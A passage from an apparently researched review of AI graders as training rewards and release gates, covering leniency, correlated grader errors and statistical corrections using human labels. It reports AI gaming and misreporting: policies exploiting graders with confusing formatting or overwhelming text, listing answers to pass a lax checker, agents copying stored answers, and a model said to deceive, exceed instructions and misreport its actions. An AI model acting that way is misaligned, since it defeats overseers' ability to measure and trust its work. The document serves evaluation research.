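The overall rating fell less with the better grader. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. The remaining fall with GPT-OSS-120B came mostly from the rubric rather than from leniency about individual criteria, which the grader usually applied much as the panel did. Responses that the same panel considered worse overall scored high on the rubric, and a more accurate grader would have followed the same rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues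 suggest changing the weights, adding targeted penalties or updating the rubrics during training, but they tested none of these.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Before collecting data for the Python experiment described in the previous section, Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the standard for judging it. The reward came from test programs, not an AI grader, so the experiment isolates the effect of persistent false acceptances from a language model's other behaviors.

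Zhang trained the main model five times with the original tests, about three per problem, and five times with a separate set of about 105 per problem. Zhang planned to call the weak tests harmless if they lowered scores on new problems by less than 1.5 percentage points. The measured reduction was 0.20 points, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points, well within that limit. Both sets of runs improved on the untrained model, so failed training doesn't explain the small difference. However, the experiment could not reliably detect a real reduction of less than about 1.5 points.

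The share of false acceptances had not grown in 400 steps. To check whether growth would appear with more training, Zhang preregistered runs of 800 steps with the other two models, DeepSeek Coder and Llama, and again found none. This is good evidence that the share did not grow for DeepSeek Coder. The evidence for Llama is weaker, because the test would have missed a rise of four points about 63% of the time.

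Zhang used a check that takes little compute to predict, before training, which problems would produce grading errors. He had the untrained model write 16 programs for each problem and measured the share that passed the weak tests but failed the thorough ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false acceptances during training. On the problems that the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the thorough tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

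Training seems to have kept rewarding mistakes that the models already made. Zhang looked at 11 problems with persistent false acceptances. On nine of them, the accepted programs from untrained models contained the typical wrong output at least as often as those from trained models. In 12% to 14% of the groups with an accepted program, every accepted program was a false acceptance, so training rewarded only wrong programs. Even so, the share of such groups didn't grow.

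*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result with another rule-based checker. The models had to work out a rule that explains why some trains go east, for example that eastbound trains carry a red car. The lax checker tested only whether an answer gave the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains. The strict checker renamed the trains first, so that a real rule would still pass but a list of names would fail.

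Helff and colleagues trained two identical models, one with the lax checker and one with the strict checker. For the model trained with the lax checker, a gap between the lax and strict rewards appeared midway through training and kept widening, while for the other model it stayed near zero.

Listing the trains works on every puzzle, unlike a bug in one Python program. That difference could explain why errors grew in the train experiment but not in the Python one, and it fits the theory of exploitable leniency. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so the explanation needs a direct test, such as giving the Python tests a flaw that lets the same kind of wrong program pass on every problem.

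#### Whether AI graders would catch the bugs

Zhang also had frontier AI models grade the programs by reading them, without running them. Each grader's score was the chance that it rated a random correct program above a random false acceptance, so guessing would score 50%. Three graders scored between 79% and 96% on programs by the small trained models. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro judged their own programs, their scores fell to 62% and 64%. Each did about as badly on the other's programs, but the comparison was too imprecise to show whether models are worse at judging their own work.

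Zhang treats this part as exploratory, and it covers only two authors and one set of problems. If the pattern holds generally, a grader that easily catches a weak policy's errors could miss many more errors as the policy improves.

### Training that collapsed

The worst result with an AI grader comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen policies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The grader, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, is very small by current standards. It saw the problem, the policy's working and answer, and the correct answer, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The table shows the policies' true accuracy on test problems.

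| Reward and safeguard | 0.5-billion-parameter policy | 1.5-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Rule-based check, no safeguard | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| AI grader, no safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| AI grader, penalty for moving away from the starting model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| AI grader, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Ackermann and colleagues found that training taught policies to fill their answers with meaningless formatting that confused the grader. Without a safeguard, the larger policy lost nearly all its ability to answer the problems. The grader's task was easy, since it only had to compare an answer with the correct one. Luong and colleagues' checker did the same job with a much stronger model and almost never accepted a wrong answer, but nobody had trained a policy against it.

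Gradient regularisation tries to steer training away from such exploits. The idea is that an exploit often depends on a precise form of answer, so a small change to the policy loses the reward. Around such a narrow peak, the reward changes steeply and the gradient (the direction and size of the update that would raise the reward fastest) is large. Ackermann and colleagues therefore maximise

expected reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²,

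where γ sets the strength of the penalty. In their unprotected runs, the gradient grew just as the policy began to exploit the grader, which fits this explanation.

They warn that the method could fail if a broad range of similar wrong answers gets a high reward. GPT-4o-mini's errors in the rubric experiment seem closer to this case, because it credited many kinds of near miss. Mahmoud and colleagues used a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, but exploitation still grew.

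Ackermann and colleagues ran the smaller policy three times but the larger one apparently only once, so the exact figure of 1.9% may not be repeatable. Other experiments with small graders had similar results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies trained with graders based on Qwen3-1.7B and checked with GPT-OSS-120B. All the policies eventually earned very high training rewards. When the graders answered directly, the policies' scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell very low. When the graders reasoned first, those scores peaked higher and then declined less. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) likewise reports that policies easily exploit AI graders of mathematics that have not been specially trained to grade.

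### An exploit in a partly rule-based grader

Developers can limit what an AI grader decides by checking everything else with fixed rules. *Gaia2*, by Froger, Andrews and colleagues at Meta (2026), uses this approach to grade AI agents on a set of tasks in a simulated smartphone. Fixed rules check whether the agent took the right actions, in the right order and at the right time. An AI grader, Llama 3.3 70B, judges only flexible content such as the text of an email.

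When Froger and colleagues used the first version of this grader as a reward, the agent still exploited it. On search tasks, the agent only has to send the user an answer, so the result depends almost entirely on the grader's judgment of one message. The agent learned to send increasingly complex text that overwhelmed the grader and contained no meaningful answer. Froger and colleagues then added a general check on message style, which stopped the exploit in later runs.

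In a test on 450 runs that people had labelled, 99% of the runs that the combined grader accepted were real successes, compared with 53% for an AI grader that judged everything by itself. Froger and colleagues don't say whether they measured the combined grader before or after adding the style check. The labelled runs came from agents powered by various models on Gaia2 tasks, so they may have contained no examples of the exploit. A grader can do very well on such a test and still have a weakness that appears only when a policy is trained against it.

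### Whether leniency compounded

The previous section defined leniency as compounding when accepted errors make up a growing share of all outputs. Leniency met that test with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, because the policy gained credit that the panel would not have given, while the reward from the panel itself stayed flat or fell. Leniency almost certainly also compounded in the collapse that Ackermann and colleagues describe, where the policy eventually got 98% of problems wrong. It didn't measurably compound with GPT-OSS-120B or with Zhang's weak Python tests.

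When errors grew, the policy could exploit the same weakness in the grader on nearly every prompt, by covering more topics, adding confusing text or listing examples. Policy size had a less consistent effect. Exploitation grew at about the same rate in Mahmoud and colleagues' three policies, whereas Ackermann and colleagues' larger policy collapsed and their smaller one improved. The controlled comparisons all used policies with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show what a frontier model would do with a grader of similar ability.

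Starting error rates distinguished the weak grader from the strong one but predicted little else. At the start, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited nearly twice as many criteria in science as in medicine, yet exploitation rose by 12 percentage points in science and 26 in medicine. Exploitation had less room to rise in science, where it started at 63%, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. The odds that a new credit was false almost tripled in medicine and less than doubled in science. There was less real learning in science, where the error rate was higher. The panel's reward rose by at most 0.05 there, compared with 0.13 in medicine.

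The share of accepted work that was wrong before training gives a slightly better prediction. If the untrained policy met 30% of the criteria, about 31% of GPT-4o-mini's credits were false in medicine and 44% in science, compared with 15% to 17% for GPT-OSS-120B. For Zhang's weak tests, the share was 15%. Errors grew in the two cases above 30% but not in those near 15%. Any figure in between would be unreliable as a safe limit, because Egashira and colleagues found that errors with the same initial frequency could have very different effects depending on what triggered them.

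Before training on a grader's scores, a developer can learn more from the kinds of errors the grader makes than from how often it makes them. If the wrong answers the grader accepts share a feature that the policy could add to any answer, a low initial error rate offers little protection. Some weaknesses will appear only once training begins, as in Gaia2, so someone also has to keep checking the accepted outputs during training.

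## AI graders as release gates

Some release gates check single outputs, such as each answer a chatbot is about to send. Others check a whole model before a developer releases it. A lenient grader weakens both, but the effect is easiest to calculate for single outputs.

Suppose the lenient grader from the earlier examples (TPR 0.96, TNR 0.25) checks 1,000 model outputs, 100 of them bad. It passes 864 of the good outputs and 75 of the bad ones, so the share of bad outputs falls only from 10% before the gate to 8.0% after it. The table shows the effect of adding a second gate or using a better grader. Its last two rows use the error rates that Sun and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.8 on computer-use runs.

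| Gate | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs passed | Bad share of passed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| One lenient grader | 864 | 75 | 8.0% |
| Two lenient graders with independent errors | 829 | 56 | 6.4% |
| Two lenient graders with identical errors | 864 | 75 | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, rates on all runs | 820 | 11 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, rates on hard runs | 628 | 30 | 4.6% |

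Each independent gate multiplies the ratio of bad to good outputs by (1 − TNR)/TPR, which is 0.78 for the lenient grader. Bringing the bad share below 1% would take ten such gates, which together would reject a third of the good outputs. One good grader lowers the bad share nearly as much and rejects far fewer good outputs, as long as the outputs aren't unusually hard to judge.

### Graders that share errors

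In practice, two graders' errors will usually be correlated but not identical. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

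Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error when the key is wrong. Such mistakes can hardly explain all of it. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

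Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. An invented example shows why. Suppose a grader answers 80% of the questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 60% correctly, all of them among the grader's 80%. Both are wrong on the remaining 20%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those questions, the grader marks those answers correct too, and the weaker model scores 60 + 12 = 72%. A stronger model answers 90% correctly, including everything the grader gets right. If it shares the grader's wrong answer on 60% of the remaining 10%, it scores 80 + 6 = 86%. The true difference of 30 points shrinks to 14, and the weaker model, which a release gate is most meant to stop, gains 12 points.

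*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI graders and found that all of them gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The graders marked written answers as right or wrong without a key. The paper measured similarity by how often a grader and a model gave the same answers, including the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracy would predict. The effect remained after adjusting for the models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. A grader that reads a full answer may still do better than one that only compares it with its own answer.

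In one case, the grader Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time. The two formats aren't equally hard, so the gaps between acceptance rate and accuracy don't measure leniency exactly, but the grader ranked the two models in the wrong order. Choosing a grader from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models from different companies can also be similar.

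#### How much a second opinion adds

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among graders directly, using pairs of answers for which the better one was known. Their main panel had ten graders, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.206. For *n* graders with an average error correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent graders is

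*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

which here gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. The number describes how much information the votes contain. It doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote would be.

More accurate graders shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better answer in 91% to 93% of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. On a set of safety comparisons, their accuracy averaged only 71% and the correlation was 0.60. These results show that strong graders from three companies tend to fail on the same items, although the comparisons did not test leniency.

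If two lenient gates had an error correlation of 0.56 on both good and bad outputs, 7.3% of the outputs that passed both would be bad. An independent second gate would reduce the bad share only slightly, and this one would achieve less than half of that reduction. Unanimous approval by a larger panel can also be misleading. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine graders were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

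Adding graders can't remove the errors they all share. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past every one of the fourteen graders of programming feedback described earlier. If that pattern held for the 1,000 outputs in the table, at least 25 of the 100 bad outputs would pass no matter how many of those graders the developer used, and bad outputs would always make up at least about 2.7% of those that passed.

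Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the errors of frontier graders and small open ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. But the small graders were right only 66% of the time. A second gate's errors can easily be independent because the gate is less accurate, so a low correlation alone doesn't make two graders a good pair of gates.

Shared errors also affect comparisons between an old model and its replacement. A developer might have ten graders compare the two on 100 prompts and treat the result as 1,000 independent votes. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' resampled comparisons, this method produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each prompt once. A developer could therefore announce an improvement that the evidence doesn't support.

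AI graders can share errors without being lenient. The rubric graders in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* made the same mistakes as each other, but they marked most kinds of work too low. The study also simulated two-stage grading, in which a cheap model passes its least confident verdicts to a language model. Even with the best confidence cut-off chosen in hindsight, two-stage grading was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single grader, because the language model was mostly wrong where the cheap model was wrong.

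The grader that supplied the rewards in training is probably the worst choice for a release gate. In the invented example of exploitable leniency, the trained policy was right 75% of the time, and the grader accepted nearly all of its remaining errors. Passing the policy's outputs through that grader again would leave the share of wrong answers at 25%. Such a gate would also approve a model whose reward had kept rising while its quality fell.

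### Pass marks and small biases

A small bias matters most when a model or output has to reach a fixed score. Suppose experts would give a set of replies an average score of 4.0 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and only replies they would score at least 4.5 should reach users. If the scores follow a bell curve, 16% of the replies qualify. A grader that ranks the replies perfectly but scores each one 0.25 points too high would pass 31%, and experts would score about half of those below 4.5. In the mental-health study described earlier, most of the biases for empathy, helpfulness and guidance were larger than 0.25.

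The same thing happens when the pass mark applies to a whole model. With the lenient grader's rates, a model's reported pass rate is 0.75 + 0.21*g*, where *g* is the true share of good outputs. A developer who requires a pass rate of 90% will release a model with only 72% good outputs. Raising the requirement to 95% happens to correct this, since a model then needs about 95% good outputs to pass. But the developer would have to know both error rates to choose that mark. Models' scores would also be close together, so chance would matter more. A model with 90% good outputs has an expected pass rate of 93.9%, and on a test of 1,000 outputs it would reach 95% about 7% of the time.

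*Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes a compliance gate in which an operator sets a fixed minimum score on every criterion for each use. The system stops sending requests to a model that falls below any of these minimums. This prevents a strong score on one criterion from hiding a weak score on another, but it doesn't protect against a grader that raises all the scores. In the preliminary experiments, four small models with at most 7 billion parameters graded each other's outputs but not their own.

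*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a grader that accepts a response only if it passes all three criteria, including whether it addresses what the user asked. This rule is most likely to reject responses that are bad in several ways. If the grader had the lenient grader's error rates on each criterion, and its errors were independent, it would accept 42% of responses that fail all three criteria but 69% of those that fail only one, such as a fluent, relevant answer with one serious mistake.

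### Published designs and checks against people

Several published designs give AI graders a limited role in release decisions. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) sets out a gate for systems that help banks investigate fraud and money laundering. A change to the model or its prompt goes through six stages:

1. Human investigators judge cases.
2. Fixed rules check the format of the outputs and their compliance with policy.
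3. A program scores the outputs against reference answers.
4. Several AI graders score them against a rubric.
5. The team promotes the new version or returns to the old one.
6. After release, the team monitors the new version in a limited or parallel trial.

Investigators still make the final compliance review. Mixing people, fixed rules and AI graders is sensible given the evidence on shared errors, because a program that checks for a missing field is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model. But the public benchmark leaves out the local data used to validate the gate, so outsiders can't recheck how closely the graders' judgments match the investigators'.

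*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends AI graders for screening and for catching regressions between versions, but not as the final authority on high-stakes decisions. It also advises developers to compare a grader with human labels before using it and again whenever the provider updates the underlying model. This is good advice, but a standard like the one it suggests, a correlation above 0.7 with human scores, can't detect leniency, as Mistral 7B's marks for trivia answers showed. A developer using a fixed pass mark should check the grader's signed bias near that mark and the share of bad outputs it accepts.

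The tests behind a release gate often rely on AI graders too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety tests. Of these, 166 mainly or only reported how often a model passed or failed, usually without distinguishing minor faults from severe ones. Ground truth typically came from an automated labeller or an AI grader. Yu and colleagues argue that these rates can't show how much harm a model would do in real use unless someone compares them with what happens there.

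Their example shows how difficult such a comparison is. They had an AI grader judge chatbots' replies to American teenagers with mental-health problems, and its scores exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 replies. Most disagreements arose when the expert saw a meaning that the teenager hadn't stated. They estimated from the grader's scores that 4.2% of teenagers' ChatGPT conversations about self-injury get an inadequate reply, which is about 100,000 conversations a month. At that rate, a random sample of 30 replies would include only one or two inadequate ones. A check of that size can't show whether the grader recognises them, so the estimate could be far too high or too low.

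### Failures in self-improving agents

Wahi's September 2026 field report describes what went wrong when AI graders helped control automatic updates. In Wahi's system, an AI model proposes changes to another agent's instructions, a grader called the Teacher reviews each one, and a coordinating program applies the approved changes and reruns the tests. Wahi used the system for several months on contract analysis, legal compliance and code review.

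Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, although the paper's list has twelve entries. The failures fall into four classes: errors of judgment by the grader, faults in the scoring software, wrong labels, and exploitation of the score by the system being tested.

In one lenient verdict, the AI grader gave a user interface component 4 out of 5, while the human expert gave it 2. The component subscribed to events when it started but never cancelled the subscriptions when it closed, so it gradually used up memory. This kind of leniency was visible only in the code reviews, where both the grader and people gave numerical scores. The legal tests recorded only a pass or a fail.

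Graders also erred by being too strict. An agent correctly flagged a contract clause for its illegal 36-month term and automatic renewal, but the grader failed the agent for overlooking a stray semicolon in the same clause. In another case, a grader rejected a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase.

Several of the worst results had little to do with the grader's judgment:

- Agents with access to files found stored answers and copied them. They passed all 47 contract cases, but only 68.1% when they ran without file access. One of the 47 cases was impossible to pass honestly because of a mistake in its answer, and that exposed the cheating.
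- A proposed update replaced a grader's whole rubric with a placeholder. The grader's replies became unreadable, so the scoring program silently recorded a 3 for everything. This reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the gate promoted the broken version until a human audit found it.
- A data error marked a contract with missing tax clauses as compliant. The system then deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions to match the label.

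Wahi recorded problems that came up during work on other goals and did not search for failures systematically. The collection therefore shows that such failures happen in working systems, but not how common each one is, and Wahi warns readers not to infer frequencies from it. All the agents and graders came from one company's model family.

The record of blocked changes provides better evidence about the gate. In roughly fifty rounds of updates, the Teacher approved six changes that lowered the agent's test results, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests exposed all six, and the system reversed them. The Teacher could only predict a change's effects from reading it, so a better grader might have made some of the same mistakes. Wahi's main recommendation is that an AI grader should never be able to overrule a failed mechanical check.

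The system also let the proposing model see the Teacher's objections and revise a rejected change up to three times. Wahi admits that a change accepted on the third try may only be better at satisfying the Teacher. Even if the model learns nothing from the objections, retries make a gate more lenient. If a grader rejects 75% of bad changes and judges each attempt independently, a bad change has a 58% chance of passing within three attempts (1 − 0.75³). A developer who measures the grader's errors on single attempts would expect 25%.

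### OpenAI's release decisions

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o that flattered them, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced their anger and doubts. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests of the update's abilities and behaviour generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users.

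This account doesn't mention AI graders. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, so even a perfect grader could have missed the problem on the existing tests. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The case is still relevant to AI graders because people's approval distorted both the training and the release decision. When the same preference influences both, the release gate is likely to pass flaws that training introduced. OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the user trials looked good. Before this, it had used tests of deception and hallucination mostly to track progress.

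*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than the previous one on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its own actions.

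Jain's reasons concern the model's behaviour, not how anyone graded it, so the decision isn't evidence that the grader was lenient or strict. A constant bias in the grader also affects a comparison between a model and its predecessor less than it affects a fixed pass mark. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't make it. An outside body that relied on the same test scores would still have to check the grader that produced them.

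OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* comes closer to tracing a faulty reward from training into released models. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures far too often. The habit came from a reward used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* explains that this reward favoured answers with creature words over otherwise similar ones. The personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Further training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI removed the reward after GPT-5.5 had begun training. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested that model, and it remained after release.

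None of these cases documents a lenient AI grader's effects from training through release to harm. The sycophancy case involved a risk to users, but the reward OpenAI singled out came from users' ratings rather than an AI grader. In the goblin case, a reward error spread from one version of a product to others, but the result was a verbal tic. To document the whole chain, a developer would have to publish the grader's errors during training, show that the same errors got past the release checks, and connect them to harm to users. Few outsiders could assemble that evidence, so the lack of such a case here is weak evidence of how often it happens.

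## Correcting scores with a sample of human labels

A developer who has to use a lenient grader can correct the pass rate it reports. People label a sample of the outputs, and the developer compares their labels with the grader's verdicts and uses a formula to adjust the rate. This works well if the grader is fairly accurate, but if it is very lenient, the corrected rate can be less accurate than an estimate from the human labels alone.

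### The basic formula

The reported pass rate *p* equals the false positive rate plus J × *g*, where *g* is the true share of good outputs. Solving for *g* gives

*g* = (*p* − false positive rate) / J.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The lenient grader from the earlier examples has a false positive rate of 0.75 and a J of 0.21. If its pass rate is 94.425%, the true rate is (0.94425 − 0.75) / 0.21, or 92.5%.

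Dividing by J also multiplies chance errors, here by 4.8. On a test of 1,000 outputs, the reported rate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.7 points. The corrected rate has a standard error of 3.5 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 86% to 99%.

That calculation assumes the developer knows both error rates exactly. In practice they come from a calibration set, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

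[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *g*)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/*m*₀ + *g*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / J²,

where *n* is the number of outputs that only the grader marked, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the calibration set. If experts label 200 random outputs from this model, only about 15 will be bad, and the standard error rises to about 8 points. The share of good outputs among those 200 labels would itself have a standard error of only 1.9 points. The developer would do better to ignore the grader.

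Labeling more outputs improves the estimate slowly because bad outputs are rare. Measuring this grader's true negative rate (TNR) to within ten percentage points takes 72 bad outputs, and finding that many takes about 960 random labels.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats using the same number of human labels directly, assuming the grader can mark unlimited outputs. If TPR and TNR are equal, both must be at least 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are good. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The same formula applies there, with "this model wins" in place of "good". None of the seven met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons.

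On Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced the bias (average error) in six models' win rates almost to zero, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

The formula can give impossible results when one of the error rates is estimated from only a few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct the rates reported by a grader that checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For the MovieLens catalogue, the TNR came from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. A corrected rate falls below zero whenever the reported rate is lower than the estimated false positive rate. The labelling form also showed people the grader's verdict, which, according to the paper, would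 bias their labels towards that verdict and make the grader look more accurate.

Correcting an accurate grader's scores takes far fewer labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the classifier correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a J of 0.84. Correcting the results for 65,704 pairs therefore magnified chance errors only 1.2 times. To estimate the uncertainty in the corrected result, the study recalculated it 10,000 times with resampled papers and redrawn error rates.

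### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many AI grades with a few human ones, without estimating TPR and TNR. It works like this:

1. The grader marks a large number of one model's outputs.
2. People label a random sample of outputs from the same model, and the grader marks these too.
3. The developer subtracts the human pass rate on the sample from the grader's.
4. The developer subtracts that difference from the grader's pass rate on the large set.

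Suppose the lenient grader passes 94.4% of 1,000 outputs. On a separate sample of 200, it passes 189 and the experts pass 185. The grader's pass rate on the sample is 2 points higher than the experts', so the corrected rate for the 1,000 outputs is 92.4%.

A tuned version lets the developer choose how much to rely on the grader. The estimate is

human rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the large set − grader's rate on the sample).

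The human labels supply the estimate, and the grader's scores only adjust for a sample that happened to be better or worse than usual. This is the method above when λ = 1, and it ignores the large set when λ = 0. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for accept-or-reject verdicts, the estimate with the best λ is as precise in large samples as any standard method can achieve. They also prove that even the untuned version is more precise than the basic formula unless the grader is perfect.

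The table gives standard errors in percentage points, calculated with these variance formulas for 1,000 AI-graded outputs and 200 separate human labels. The second grader has the error rates that Sun and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.8 on computer-use runs.

| Estimate | Lenient grader, 92.5% good | Claude Opus 4.8, 43.2% good |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate, uncorrected | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Basic formula, error rates known exactly | 3.5 | 2.0 |
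| Basic formula, error rates from the labels | about 8 | 3.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Human labels alone | 1.9 | 3.5 |

The uncorrected rate varies least, but it is about two points too high in both columns. Among the corrected rates, using the lenient grader barely reduces the standard error compared with using the human labels alone, while using Claude Opus 4.8 reduces it by about a third.

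Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the gain as an effective number of human labels:

*m* / [1 − ρ²(1 − *m*/*N*)],

where *m* is the number of labels, *N* is the total number of outputs and ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. For the lenient grader, ρ² is about 0.06, so 200 labels are worth 210. For Claude Opus 4.8 it is about 0.63, and 200 labels are worth roughly 420.

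Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends using a grader with a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which human labels were worth about 1.6 times as much on average, and advises against using one with a ρ² below 0.2. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition, with 15 as the minimum. People must label a random sample, not the cases that look interesting. Developers also cannot use those labels to improve the grading prompt, because the grader would then look more accurate on them than it is on other cases.

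The correction is still needed when a grader agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of rating scales, tests on uncorrected scores found false differences most often when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the grader has little random error.

Results on real data are less impressive than the theory. Chen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models. There were 414 to 494 comparisons per pair, and 10% of them had human labels. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned method, 0.35 to 0.44 with the untuned one and 0.76 to 0.96 with the basic formula. But by the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals at most about 0.26 wide. The AI graders seem to have added nothing, which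 isn't surprising because their J was between 0.14 and 0.46.

Lyu and Thompson (2026) reached a similar result in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, using workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. Combining the ratings with AI grades made the estimates only slightly more precise, if at all.

### Estimating many models and graders together

Jain and colleagues reused labels from older models to estimate the quality of new ones. Their 14 models each wrote feedback on students' programs and graded the feedback from all 14, which gave 196 reported pass rates. The same equation as before relates each rate to one model's true share of valid comments and one grader's TPR and TNR. The 196 equations have 42 unknowns: 14 shares, 14 TPRs and 14 TNRs.

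A program searches for the 42 values that best reproduce the 196 pass rates. For the models that have human labels, it also penalizes estimates that differ from the measured values. Jain and colleagues weighted differences in TNR ten times as heavily as differences in TPR.

The pass rates alone can't determine the true shares of valid comments, even though there are more observations than unknowns. The lenient grader passes 94.4% of comments when 92.5% are valid. A grader with the same TPR and a TNR of 0.46 would pass the same percentage if 96.25% were valid. If every model's true share of invalid comments were half as large, similar changes in every grader's TNR would leave all 196 pass rates the same. Human labels are needed to choose between these explanations. Without any labels, the method's largest error was 15.8 points.

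With human labels for one model, the method did about as well as the best voting rule, whose largest error was 2.8 points. With labels for five, its error fell to 1.2 points. Only six models had labels, so using five left one to test. Part of the improvement comes from comparing an average of these single-model errors (1.2) with the largest of six errors (2.8). Five of the six models had true shares between 92.8% and 95.4%, and guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points without any grader. The method roughly halves that error, which is useful but less impressive than it first appears.

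This method also needs many labels. Jain and colleagues labelled every comment from each model, about 1,000 per model, so their best result used around 5,000. By labelling 1,000 of a new model's own comments, a developer could measure the model's share of valid comments with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Reusing old labels saves work only if the developer expects to test many new models and the graders make errors at the same rates on all of them.

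### Error rates that differ between models

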